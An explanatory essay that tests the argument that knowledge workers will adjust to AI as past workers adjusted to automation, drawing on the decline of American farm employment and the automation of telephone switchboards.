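# Does past adjustment to automation predict how knowledge workers will fare under AI?

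## The argument from past automation

Automation means giving machines tasks that people used to do. Over the past two centuries it has shrunk many occupations, including farm work, hand weaving and telephone switching, and the workforce as a whole has moved into other work. Knowledge work is paid work whose main output is information, analysis, decisions or text, such as accounting, programming, law or research, and AI systems now do a growing number of its tasks. Many people make the argument from past automation, which is that knowledge workers will come through this episode too because the workforce came through earlier ones. Economists disagree about this argument, partly because they mean different things by "come through".

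*Don't Panic* (Higgins, 2026), a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, gives a typical version of the argument. A century and a half ago, most people worked on farms. Modern techniques then removed most of the need for their labour, but widespread unemployment did not follow. "History teaches that these fears are usually misplaced," Higgins writes. An essay from the Hoover Institution makes the stronger claim that anyone who had ever predicted that new jobs would not replace old ones "would have always been wrong".

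Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia and at the AI company Anthropic, takes the other side. He argues that if developers build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do more or less any mental task a person can, then "we are not looking at another Industrial Revolution" (quoted in Tawil 2026, *The AI Labor Debate*), and labour itself might become optional for the economy. Korinek can hold this view and still accept everything Higgins reports about farms, because they disagree over whether the past record applies to AI.

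Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. When automation cut demand for a skill, the workforce moved to other skills and employment recovered.
2. This happened because pay signalled where employers wanted workers, people trained for that work, and new kinds of work appeared.
3. The same causes will operate when AI automates knowledge work.
4. So knowledge workers will adjust.

Popular versions of the argument tend to give the opening premise and the conclusion but skip the steps between them. Ip (2026), in *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don’t Bet on It Now*, is more careful and names three ways new technology offsets the jobs it eliminates. It makes some of the remaining workers more productive and better paid, helps create new businesses, and makes some goods cheaper, which leaves consumers with money to spend on other things that people must produce.

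All three channels create vacancies but don't supply the workers to fill them. For example, if cheaper legal work leaves households with more to spend on home nursing, nurses' pay rises, but people still have to notice the higher pay, get into nursing school and spend years there. Premise 2 therefore depends on both demand and supply, and either can fail without the other.

### What a machine does to a job

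A task is a piece of work, such as reviewing a contract. An occupation, such as lawyer, is a bundle of tasks that one person does for pay. A machine can take over many of an occupation's tasks without ending the occupation. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggests the same of AI, which may take over many tasks within jobs, "but perhaps not the jobs themselves". *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) counts single performances of a task, because a firm may use AI to review some contracts and not others.

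A technology is a substitute for a worker if it lowers demand for that worker's labour, and a complement if it raises it. The same technology can be a substitute for one worker and a complement for another, so whether AI is a substitute or a complement depends on which worker is meant. In a city where taxi drivers once had to memorise the streets, for example, a navigation app would be a substitute for the veteran whose living depended on that knowledge, and a complement for the newcomer who can drive well but does not know the way.

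Korinek and colleagues build both relations into one model. Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and whichever is cheaper does the work. Across tasks, they are complements. A task's share of total spending is proportional to its relative cost raised to the power 1 − σ, where σ (the elasticity of substitution) measures how easily one task can replace another. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5. If AI cuts the relative cost of contract review to a quarter, its share of spending halves, since the square root of a quarter is a half. The freed spending goes to tasks that have not become as cheap, some of which people still do. If σ is above 1, spending moves towards the automated task instead. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that published estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1.

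In 2019, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out two opposing forces on labour demand, according to Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed*. Displacement is the loss of demand when a machine takes over people's tasks, and reinstatement is the gain when new tasks appear that people do better or more cheaply than machines. In Tawil's supermarket checkout example, four kiosks replace four cashiers and one employee oversees the kiosks, so four jobs are displaced and one is reinstated.

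Tawil notes that average productivity rises in this shop, while Quartz, drawing on Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, describes the productivity benefit of kiosks as small. These claims are consistent because customers now do the scanning unpaid. Output per employee rises, but groceries get no cheaper, so shoppers have nothing extra to spend elsewhere and Ip's third channel does not operate. Acemoglu and Johnson call this "so-so automation".

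### Three things "adjust" can mean

The conclusion that knowledge workers will adjust could mean that total employment does not fall, that workers who lose their jobs recover, or that pay keeps rising. People switch between these meanings, often within a paragraph, but evidence for one does not establish the others.

Total employment does not measure whether the people who lose jobs find new ones. The economist Alex Tabarrok told Fortune (2026) that roughly 5 million new jobs appear in the United States each month while 4.8 million disappear, and that AI will be one more change of that sort. On those figures, employment grows by 200,000 a month whether everyone who lost a job finds a new one or they all stay out of work while school-leavers take the new jobs.

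Incumbent workers, who are already trained and employed when automation reaches their occupation, can fare differently from entering cohorts, people of similar age who start work after the automation has begun and can choose their training accordingly. The difference matters most when adjustment happens between generations. Tabarrok (2026) writes in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, "A retiring accountant need not retrain as a nurse." A young person goes into nursing instead of accounting, so accounting shrinks and nursing grows without putting anyone out of work. The example does not cover incumbents who are far from retirement, such as an accountant of forty. Tabarrok also concedes that retirement and entry will contribute little to adjustment by 2030, though they matter over ten years.

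The recovery of individual workers also does not show that total employment has recovered. A displaced accountant who quickly becomes an office manager has recovered, but if someone else would otherwise have had that job, total employment is no higher.

Steady employment is also weak evidence about pay. Chandar, in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, points out that most adults have to work in order to consume. When demand for their labour falls, few can afford to stop working, so their wages or hours fall instead. One would therefore expect a stable employment rate whether pay was rising or falling. Chandar also describes a case in which fewer people work because AI has made them rich enough not to need to.

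Pay also needs to be broken down. The skill premium is the extra pay a skill earns over work that does not need it. If a receptionist earns $20 an hour and one who speaks a second language earns $23, the premium for the language is 15%. Translation software could eliminate that premium while both receptionists keep their jobs. Average pay can also mislead. A firm that employs five juniors at $40,000 and five seniors at $80,000 pays $60,000 on average. If it dismisses the juniors, the average goes up to $80,000 even though nobody's pay has increased.

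The labour share is the fraction of national income, or of a sector's value added, that goes to workers. A bakery that adds $100,000 of value in a year and pays $60,000 in wages has a labour share of 60%. If new ovens raise value added to $132,000 and total wages stay the same, the share falls to about 45%, even though the bakers as a group earn as much as before.

Korinek and colleagues reach those proportions for the whole US economy in the most extreme of their three scenarios for 2030. In that scenario, output is about 32% higher than it would have been without AI, the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, and total labour income barely changes. Tabarrok takes this as evidence that a falling labour share need not mean falling labour income. But wages in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while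 wages in all other occupations end up 34% higher, and nearly one in five cognitive workers has no job. Returning total wages in cognitive occupations to their no-AI level would cost about 9% of GDP.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios, but the scenarios show that the three outcomes can diverge within a single consistent model. The model still leaves the fate of individuals largely open. It includes no loss of earnings from abandoned experience, so a software engineer who finds work as an electrician immediately earns the going wage there.

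For a long time, economists had less reason to separate these questions. David Autor of MIT told a journalist in HBR Arabic's *AI Is Making Economists Rethink the Story of Automation* that older models were built on the assumption that new technology would help some workers more than others but harm none. As digital technology spread, he said, considerable evidence emerged that it had made some people worse off.

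### Who holds which position

Tawil, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts the prominent commentators into three loose camps, which differ on how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably and how much new work will follow.

| Camp | Prominent members | AI does many work tasks reliably | Creation of new jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sam Altman (OpenAI), Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft), Anton Korinek | Within 5 to 10 years | Weak |
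| Patient | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Princeton computer scientists), Daron Acemoglu (MIT economist) | In more than 10 years | Moderate |
| Excited | Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan (venture capitalists), David Autor with conditions | Views vary | Strong |

Andreessen accepts the whole argument and goes further, claiming that "technology doesn’t destroy jobs and never will". Autor is closer to saying that the argument could hold if firms and governments use AI well. In a June 2026 *Wall Street Journal* panel, excerpted in MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, Autor said that technology "automates, it complements and it creates new expertise and new work". But Autor has also described the revival of middle-class work through AI as a possibility, and declined to call it a forecast.

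The alarmed reject premise 3. According to Tawil, Amodei argues that many earlier technologies improved over decades, affected particular sectors and left people clear roles, such as operating the new machines, whereas AI has improved within a few years and threatens junior staff in many fields at once. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* records Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Jerome Powell, while chair of the Federal Reserve, took a milder form of this position, saying that past transitions had ended with enough jobs for people but "This may be different."

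The patient camp does not need to dispute premise 3, because it expects change to be slow enough for the usual adjustments to keep up. Its members argue partly from what AI cannot yet do, but such claims go out of date quickly, and Tawil was writing in April 2026. They also argue that organisations change slowly. Factories, for example, took more than forty years to redesign their floors around electricity.

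The camps are less distinct than they look in a table. Acemoglu belongs to the patient camp, but was one of five economists who predicted that AI would cause a net loss of jobs when the *Wall Street Journal* polled a panel in June 2026. Eight predicted no change and two a net gain. Chandar, also among the five, thinks the poll combined several questions into one. Chandar took "net jobs" to mean the share of prime-age adults in the labour force and had about fifty years in mind, while those who answered "no change" may have meant "very small" or "very uncertain". Readers can infer little about premise 3 from the vote without knowing how each economist interpreted the question.

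Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, whom Tawil counts as a conditional optimist, helped organise the statement behind Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Its signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates, warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* reports that many economists still dismiss forecasts like Amodei's and would rather argue about how hard the transition will be than about where it ends. This shifts the debate from total employment to what happens to people during the transition.

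The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) cites a survey in which the average American put their chance of losing their job within five years at 22%. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults what they expected of AI and ran the model with the median answers. The results were close to the middle scenario, with GDP 8% higher by 2030 and cognitive employment 4% lower.

### Why a few past cases are weak evidence

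The Hoover essay's rule is a generalization from a few past episodes. People usually cite the farm, the factory, the switchboard and the office. These episodes overlap in time, and several happened in the same growing economy, so they provide fewer independent tests than the list suggests. Whether an episode counts as successful adjustment also depends on what one measures. Tawil notes that after the mechanised loom spread, wages and employment in hand weaving fell sharply and many thousands of artisans lost their work. That episode can still count as a success if one tracks jobs across the whole economy, but not if one tracks the weavers.

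The argument's main weakness is that a list of past cases does not explain them, and a longer list would not fix this. If AI is a much larger change than earlier automation, how knowledge workers fare will depend on why earlier workers were able to adjust. Similarly, whether a bridge can carry a much heavier lorry than before depends on its structure, however many light ones it has carried.

At least two explanations fit the record of past automation. The first is that pay and training draw people out of any shrinking occupation, whatever the machine. The second is that displaced workers could move only because each machine took over a limited set of tasks and left humans the work that required judgement, creativity and the handling of ambiguity. Quartz gives the second explanation and adds that AI is aimed at those same capacities. Both explanations predict what happened after the tractor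 and the automatic telephone exchange. If they make that record equally likely, then by Bayes' rule it does not change the odds between them, however many cases it contains. Their predictions differ for a machine that can do mental work in general, and history has at best partial examples of one. The old cases can still help to choose between the two explanations, but only if one looks at who moved, what drew them and what they already knew how to do.

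## How the farm workforce shrank

Farming is the largest of the past cases and the one people cite most. Farms employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 4% in 1970, according to *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005), a US Department of Agriculture report. The share fell by an average of about half a percentage point a year. Relative to its size the year before, it shrank by about 2% a year up to 1945 and by 5.4% a year from then to 1970.

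The farm share of the population can fall even when the number of people living on farms does not. Amber Waves (2005), the U.S. Department of Agriculture's magazine, gives that share and the number of farms. Multiplying the share by the total population gives a rough count of the people living on farms.

| Year | Farm share of employment | People living on farms | Number of farms |
|---|---|---|---|
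| 1900 | 41% | 30 million | 5.7 million |
| 1930 | 21.5% | 31 million | 6.3 million |
| 1945 | 16% | 24 million | 5.9 million |
| 1970 | 4% | 10 million | 2.9 million |

Between 1900 and 1930, farming's share of employment fell by almost half, but the farm population stayed about the same and the number of farms rose. In 1850, according to Historical Statistics of the United States, 64% of the workforce was in agriculture and 11.7 million people lived on farms. By 1900, agriculture's share had already fallen by more than a third, while the farm population had grown to two and a half times its 1850 size.

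For a long time, farming shrank only relative to the rest of the economy. Farm families raised more children than the farms needed, the extra children found other work, and few established farmers had to give up farming. The absolute decline came mostly after 1945, when the farm population and the number of farms each fell by more than half in 25 years. PBS reports a similar fall over a longer period, with the number of Americans employed in agriculture dropping 53% between 1950 and 1998. The years after 1945 are the better comparison for an accountant worried about AI, because workers fare much worse when their occupation loses half its members than when it stops growing.

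### What the machines replaced, and when

The first important farm machines were pulled by horses. Cyrus McCormick patented a mechanical reaper in 1834 that did work people had done with hand tools. In 1850, growing an acre of corn with a walking plough and hand planting still took 30 to 35 hours of labour.

In 1900 farms still relied entirely on animals for power. Dimitri and colleagues report that there were 920,000 tractors by 1930, 2.4 million by 1945 and 4.7 million by 1960, when most of the horses and mules had gone. Tractors replaced the animals rather than the driver, but they let one driver work far more land. The average farm grew from 151 acres in 1930 to 376 in 1970, while the total area of farmland hardly changed. Harvesting by hand lasted longer, and machines for harvesting cotton, sugar beets and tomatoes became routine only by the late 1960s. Cheap fertilisers and pesticides,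 which spread quickly after 1945, also raised yields per acre.

By 1930, farming's share of employment had already fallen by nearly half, but there was still only about one tractor for every seven farms, so tractors alone don't explain the decline. Horse-drawn machinery may account for some of the early fall, but the growth of other work is an obvious alternative explanation.

### Push and pull

Economists call these two explanations labour push and labour pull. In the push account, better technology lets the same number of farmers grow more food than people will buy, because people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer (Engel's law). Farming then needs fewer workers. In the pull account, better technology outside farming raises wages there and attracts workers who could have stayed in farming.

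Both accounts predict fewer farmers and higher wages, so neither employment nor wages can tell them apart. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke (2011), in *Structural Change Out of Agriculture*, studied both channels in 12 industrialised countries. The 2009 draft of the paper sets out the method, which relies on prices. Let *A* be productivity in farming, *M* productivity in the rest of the economy, and *p* the price of manufactured goods relative to farm goods. If workers can move freely, the last worker hired must earn the same in both sectors. As people leave the land, each remaining farmer produces a little more and each additional factory worker a little less. Manufactures therefore have to become somewhat dearer to keep wages equal, which gives

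growth of *p* > growth of *A* − growth of *M*.

If manufactures get cheaper relative to food, productivity must have grown faster outside farming, which points to pull. A rise in *p* is clear evidence of push only if it is strong, because *p* would rise a little even if both sectors improved at the same rate.

In the United States, manufactured goods became steadily cheaper relative to farm goods until 1918, and more expensive after the Second World War. Direct estimates of productivity fit this pattern. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke report that from 1820 to 1948 productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster outside farming than in it. From 1948 to 2002 it grew faster in farming, at 1.7% a year against 1.4% outside it. Across the countries in the published study, workers left farming mainly because of pull (productivity growth in manufacturing) until 1920, and mainly because of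 push (productivity growth in farming) after 1960.

According to the draft, the farm share of employment across 13 countries shrank by an average of 1.5% a year, and about 0.36 percentage points a year faster when manufactures were 10% cheaper relative to food. People seem to have left farming more quickly when they had better alternatives.

The Great Depression perhaps shows most clearly that displaced farm workers could not move into other work when there was no demand for labour elsewhere. The farm share of American employment fell throughout the nineteenth and twentieth centuries except during the Depression, when some of the movement off farms reversed. This happened because jobs in town had disappeared, not because farm machinery had got any worse.

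"Pull" and "push" describe where productivity grew, not whether workers left farming voluntarily or were evicted. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke also assume that workers move at no cost and earn the same wage in both sectors, so nobody in their model loses by moving. Finding out what happened to actual workers therefore requires looking at who moved.

### Who left

A country's farm workforce can shrink because people leave farming mid-career or because young people never start. Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2022) found in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation* that new cohorts entering the labour market accounted for nearly half of the global decline in farm employment.

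In the 2021 working paper of the same title, Porzio and colleagues used censuses and surveys from 52 countries, which together have about two-thirds of the world's population, to calculate what share of the men born in each year worked in farming at each date. They looked at men aged 25 to 59 and left out women because in many countries too few were in the labour force to track.

They then split the decline into year effects and cohort effects. A year effect changes farm employment for men of all ages at once. If 50% of every age group farms in 2000 and 45% does in 2010, the whole decline is a year effect. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between men born at different times. If 60% of men born in 1940 farm all their lives and only 30% of men born in 1970 ever do, the total falls as the older men retire, even though nobody has changed jobs. Brazil's decline is close to a pure year effect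 and Indonesia's to a pure cohort effect, while most countries show a mixture of the two.

The farm share shrank by an average of 2.11% a year. Year effects accounted for 0.92 percentage points of that, and cohort effects for the remaining 56% of the decline. This calculation probably overstates the cohort share because older men find it harder to change occupation. If a man stays on the farm because he is 55, the calculation attributes it to his having been born in 1920. When Porzio and colleagues allow for age, the cohort share falls to 38%. In the nine high-income countries, it is 59% with or without the age adjustment.

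Much of the decline in farm work fits Tabarrok's example of the retiring accountant, whose job disappears while a young person trains for something else. But roughly half of the decline came from men who left farming at 25 or older. That is somewhat more encouraging for incumbent workers than a purely generational shift would be. However, the surveys track birth cohorts rather than individuals, so they cannot show whether a man who left farming at 45 did so by choice or what he earned afterwards.

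The age pattern is less encouraging. Porzio and colleagues explain it with a fixed cost of changing sector. A man of 30 has decades to earn back the cost of moving, learning new work and starting again at the bottom, while a man of 57 has only a few years. In their model, nobody in a cohort leaves farming after a certain age, however able they are, even though the pay gap keeps widening.

### Schooling and the direction of cause

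Porzio and colleagues argue that cohort effects mostly reflect differences in human capital between younger and older cohorts. They argue that human capital, the knowledge and skills that make a worker productive, is worth more outside farming than in it. A cohort with one more year of schooling on average had about 10% fewer members working in agriculture.

That correlation could arise because families who expected office jobs kept their children in school. For better evidence of causation, Porzio and colleagues collected 33 reforms that extended compulsory schooling and 77 political events, such as wars and transitions to democracy, that disrupted or expanded it. In Mozambique, for example, the war of independence from 1964 to 1975 stopped the growth of schooling, and children due to start school in those years were more likely to become farmers than the earlier trend implied. After independence,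 both trends reversed. Across all the episodes, cohorts whose schooling sped up tended to leave farming faster. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the reforms alone predict schooling only weakly (an F-statistic below 3, when the usual minimum is 10).

Porzio and colleagues estimate that the growth of human capital would account for 40% of the decline in farm employment if wages and food prices stayed fixed. In reality, farm labour becomes scarce when educated young people leave, so farm wages and food prices rise and some people who would have left stay. Taking these reactions into account, Porzio and Rossi (2022), in *Human capital growth*, put the contribution at 20%.

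People may also have stayed in school because farm jobs were disappearing. Porzio and Rossi test this with the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crop varieties from the 1960s. Countries that specialised in the affected crops needed fewer farm workers, and children there did stay in school longer. This is an example of premise 2 of the argument from past automation, that skills follow demand. But this response explains only about half of the growth in human capital. The other half had separate causes, such as cheaper schools or new compulsory schooling laws. If we simply split the 20% of the move out of farming explained by schooling in the same proportion, schooling that responded to falling farm demand explains about a tenth of the move, and schooling that expanded for other reasons explains another tenth.

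### The American high school

American farm pay is further evidence that the supply of farm workers fell as well as the demand for them. Caselli and Coleman (2001) found in *The U.S. Structural Transformation and Regional Convergence* that farm workers earned about 20% as much as other workers in 1880, 35% in 1940 and 69% in 1980. The early figures are crude, but the direction is clear. If machines had simply made farm workers redundant, one would expect their relative pay to fall. Since it rose while the workforce shrank, people must have been leaving farm work faster than demand for them was falling.

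Caselli and Coleman argue that the farm workforce shrank because each generation of farm children found it easier to learn what non-farm jobs required. When a farm family sent a child to school, it mainly lost the child's work, including during the hours spent getting there. Bicycles, cars, paved roads and, after 1920, school buses cut those hours. Buses also allowed larger schools with specialised teachers. The number of public schools with a single teacher for all grades fell from 200,000 in 1916 to 1,800 in 1970. Longer lives gave people more years to benefit from their education, and the end of segregation gave Black children in the South access to better schools.

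Much of this took place during what the economic historian Claudia Goldin calls the high school movement, between 1910 and 1940. In the 1910s and 1920s, high schools shifted from mainly preparing students for college to teaching the technical and vocational skills that factory and office employers wanted. Caselli and Coleman quote Goldin's finding that many state education reports openly acknowledged that educated farm children would leave farming. They also quote an Arkansas planter who complained in 1900 that once a youngster could read, write and do sums, "he wants to go to town".

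To test the idea, Caselli and Coleman simulated the American economy from 1880 to 1980 twice, once with the training time for non-farm work held constant and once with it falling. With constant training time, a third of the workforce is still on farms in 1980, and farm workers earn 3% of non-farm pay. With falling training time, 10% of the workforce is still on farms, which is much closer to the true figure of 3%, and relative farm pay is exactly the observed 69%. The match on pay is little evidence for the model, because Caselli and Coleman chose the fall in training time to produce it. The fall they needed is also enormous, from 15 years for the median person to less than one. Nobody has measured anything like that, and it probably includes the effects of other things that kept people on farms, such as a dislike of towns. The model also lets people choose an occupation only once, at the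 start of life, so it leaves out the mid-career moves that account for around half of the decline in Porzio and colleagues' data. It supports the claim that easier access to non-farm skills reduced the supply of farm workers, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

High schools had been expanding for 35 years when large numbers of people began leaving farming after 1945. Because states had built schools and buses had made them reachable, some of the skills were in place before the worst of the displacement, and they helped drive the move out of farming. For the argument about AI, farming is therefore at best a mixed example of skills following demand.

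The expansion of basic education was also unusual because it taught large numbers of farm children reading, arithmetic and basic technical skills, which they had previously lacked and which were useful in many growing occupations. Accountants and programmers already have that schooling and much more, so if AI displaces them, a general expansion of basic education cannot help them as it helped farm children.

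### People who stayed, and people who left late

Farm pay was catching up with pay in other work, but it stayed lower for a very long time. Agricultural economists such as Theodore Schultz and D. Gale Johnson called this gap the "farm problem". Demand for farm labour kept falling, and people did not leave farming quickly enough for incomes to even out.

Lack of schooling explains only a small part of the gap. Caselli and Coleman used data on individual workers and found that farm workers earned less than others in 1940, with a gap equal to 66% of the national average wage. Among workers of the same age, sex, race and education, the gap was 54%. By 1990 these figures had fallen to 31% and 27%. The comparison covers only wages, not what farmers earned from their own crops, and cheaper rural living may have made up some of the difference. Even so, a gap this large should not have lasted fifty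 years if higher pay elsewhere had drawn people out of farming as smoothly as premise 2 suggests.

People who stayed in farming earned more as others left, because farm labour became scarcer. This helped average pay in the South, the most agricultural region, rise from 41% of the northern level in 1880 to 90% in 1980. Caselli and Coleman attribute nearly half of the convergence by 1950 to the nationwide rise in farm pay relative to other pay, and about another third to Southerners leaving farming faster. But the gain was spread over a century, so it would have done little for someone with ten years left to work.

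The federal government also helped farmers. In the 1930s farm incomes were low even by the standards of the Depression, and there was little other work nearby. From 1933 the government supported crop prices and restricted supply, and it continued to support farm incomes in various ways for the rest of the century. Farming is therefore poor evidence that workers adjust without help.

Many farmers adjusted by taking a second job. Dimitri and colleagues report that 27% of farmers worked off the farm in 1945, and that the share of farm households with off-farm income rose from 54% in 1970 to 93% in 2002. The first figure counts farmers and the other two count households, but the upward trend is clear. Farm households used to earn less than the national average, but by 2002 they earned nearly $8,000 more, and off-farm work played a key part in the rise. Employment shares don't capture this adjustment,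 since someone who farms at weekends and drives a lorry all week may still count as a farmer.

Other farmers had less choice. According to PBS, large farms were better placed to use the new methods, and many small farmers who could not compete had to give up their land. Droughts, floods and high interest rates drove out more. In the same decades, other people left farming because factories and shops were opening in rural areas, so some neighbors presumably left for different reasons.

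Southern sharecroppers were in a weak position. They worked a landlord's land for part of the crop, so they had no farm to sell, and families that lost their place usually lost their home too. The supply controls of the 1930s paid landowners to plant less cotton, which gave them a reason to do without tenants. Mechanical harvesters later replaced hand picking. Many sharecroppers were Black and had attended segregated schools, some only briefly. Desegregation brought better schools, but only in time for their children or grandchildren. A fifty-year-old cotton picker would have found it hard to start again and had few working years left in which to benefit. The farm share of employment fell by the same amount whether he found a job in Chicago or stopped working altogether.

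## What happened to telephone operators

There were far fewer telephone operators than farm workers, but there is better evidence of what happened to individual operators. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) traced thousands of American operators from one census to the next, and separately studied the young women who started work after machines had taken over the switchboards. These young women found jobs at about the same rate as young women had before. Many of the older operators stopped working or ended up in occupations that paid less.

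### The switchboard and the dial

In 1920 operators still connected nearly all American telephone calls by hand. In a large exchange, a light on the switchboard showed an "A" operator that a caller was waiting. She asked for the number and usually passed the call to a "B" operator, who completed the connection and rang the other telephone. The "A" operator also timed the calls and wrote the billing tickets. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, report that at busy times an "A" operator might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour and a "B" operator 800 to 1,000.

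AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, wanted operators who were high school graduates of about 18, lived with their families, and had good hearing, a pleasant voice, clear handwriting and quick arithmetic. It hired no Black operators until after 1940. The job paid better than factory work but was exhausting, and up to 40% of operators left each year. In 1920, about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were operators. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that, because of the high turnover, almost 14% of those born around 1900 held the job at some point.

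Unlike most businesses, manual switching became more expensive per customer as it grew. A network with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so ten times as many subscribers means about a hundred times as many possible connections. With 45,000 subscribers, there are more than a billion. As networks grew, each operator had to reach more sockets and learn more exchange names, and more calls had to pass through several operators. By 1930 AT&T expected that it would soon need most of the eligible young women in American cities as operators if manual service kept growing at the same rate.

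Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch in 1889. In later versions, turning the telephone's dial sent electrical pulses that moved selectors at the exchange until they completed the circuit. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it saved little. By 1917 the equipment had improved, and the company's engineers recommended it for large cities, where they expected it to cut the number of operators by 70–80%. Dial service reached 32% of the telephones in AT&T's system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but it did not reach the last exchange, on an island off California, until 1978.

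Feigenbaum and Gross attribute part of the delay to how closely switching was tied to the rest of AT&T's business. Operators helped confused callers and recorded the cost of each call, so AT&T needed other ways to do both. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't do on a numeric dial until letters were added beside the digits. Automatic switching also saved little in small towns, where manual switching was still simple.

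Within any one town, however, the change was abrupt. After two or three years of preparation, engineers cut the wires to the manual switchboard and connected the new equipment within a few minutes. The exchange still needed some operators for long-distance, information and emergency calls, but this work required more experience.

### How the study compares cities

Lawrence and Lowell are similar manufacturing towns in Massachusetts, ten miles apart. Lawrence switched to dial telephone service in December 1924 and Lowell in March 1939, so only Lawrence had it at the 1930 census. Suppose the share of young women in work had fallen from 50% to 46% in Lawrence between 1920 and 1930, and from 48% to 44% in Lowell (these numbers are invented). With the same four-point fall in both towns, the dial would explain none of the fall in Lawrence.

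This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in places without the technology from the change in places with it. It removes the effects of lasting differences between towns and of anything that affected all of them equally, such as a national recession. Feigenbaum and Gross applied it to 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, where the whole city usually switched at once. Of these, 261 had switched by 1940. They dated the switches from AT&T records and local newspapers, and took employment data from the complete censuses of 1910 to 1940.

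The comparison would be misleading if AT&T had picked cities where jobs for young women were about to grow quickly. It mostly picked larger cities, so the study allows large and small cities to follow different trends. With that adjustment, young women's employment had followed similar trends before the switch in the cities that switched and the cities they are compared with. The results also held when Feigenbaum and Gross controlled for each city's projected job growth.

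The method can still miss effects that spread between cities. If operators from Lawrence had moved to Lowell and taken jobs that local women would otherwise have had, women in Lowell would have fared worse too, and comparing the two cities would understate the harm the dial caused.

### Young women who started work later

After a city automated its telephone exchanges, the number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% at once and did not recover. Nearly 2% of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women in the city disappeared. Yet the share of these women in work, about 40% of those aged 16 to 25, hardly changed, with an estimated rise of 0.03 percentage points. They were also no more likely to be married or in school.

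The best estimate is that other jobs fully replaced the lost operator jobs, but it is imprecise. The dial reduced the share of women, with or without jobs, who worked as operators by 0.66 percentage points. If none of the women who would have been operators had found other work, the share of women employed would have fallen by the same amount. The 95% confidence interval for the change in that share runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9. It just includes a fall of 0.66 points, so the employment figures alone can't quite rule out no replacement at all.

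The occupations of the women who did work help to fill the gap.

| Change in share of working women, in percentage points | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.11 |

Among all women aged 16 to 25, the share in restaurant work rose by 0.81 points and the share in secretarial work by 0.52. Some increase was inevitable, because the shares of all occupations have to add up to 100%. But if the lost share had spread across other jobs in proportion to their size, restaurant work would have gained only about 0.06 points and secretarial work 0.18. These occupations seem to have taken in many of the women who would otherwise have been operators.

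Secretarial work paid about as much as operating a switchboard, while restaurant work paid less. The shift to these jobs lowered the typical pay of the occupations held by women aged 16 to 20 by about 2%, with no detectable change for those aged 21 to 25. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), which summarizes an earlier version of the study, reports a lower age cutoff. Working women aged 16 to 18 were more likely to be in lower-paying jobs, while those aged 19 to 22 were in jobs that paid about the same as before. So employment held up partly because some teenagers took lower-paying first jobs.

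Changes in pay within each occupation are much less certain. The census did not ask about wages until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross could not compare wages before and after a switch. They compared young women's 1940 wages across cities, and with those of older women and men. They found no systematic fall, but could not rule out a change of 10% in either direction. If, for example, employers hire 0.5% more workers whenever pay falls by 1%, a 4% pay cut would have offset the loss of 2% of jobs, and this comparison would probably not have detected it.

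The case gives limited support to premise 2, that higher pay draws people into training for new work. Nobody has found a rise in secretarial pay after telephone exchanges were automated, and young women did not stay in school longer. They may have taken typing instead of another course, which the census would not show. But AT&T already wanted high school graduates with clear handwriting and quick arithmetic, and these women needed little more training to do office work.

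### Operators who already had the job

Historians usually link people between censuses by name, age and birthplace, which fails for women who change their names when they marry. Feigenbaum and Gross instead used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people build family trees and attach old records to their relatives. This let them follow about 27,000 operators for ten years, roughly one in six of those they looked for. They weighted the sample to make it more representative.

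They matched most of these operators with other working women from the same neighbourhood of similar age and the same race and marital status. They then asked whether operators did worse relative to these neighbours in cities that switched to dial than in cities that did not.

Operators in cities that switched to dial service were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later. Only about a quarter would have stayed that long without the switch, so switching reduced the number who stayed by about a third. The effect was larger for operators over 25, at 12 to 14 points, because more of them had made a career of the job. Few displaced operators found other work in the telephone industry or at private switchboards in offices and hotels. Older operators were somewhat more likely to move away.

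Operators over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all. The estimated fall for younger operators was about 3 or 4 points, which could be due to chance.

The seven-point average understates the effect on the women who were displaced, because it includes women who would have left the switchboard anyway. Among operators over 25, the fall in employment was more than half as large as the fall in the number still working as operators. If the dial harmed only those who would otherwise have stayed, about half of the women it displaced were out of work ten years later. Some may have been content to stop working, and weak evidence suggests that more of the older single operators married.

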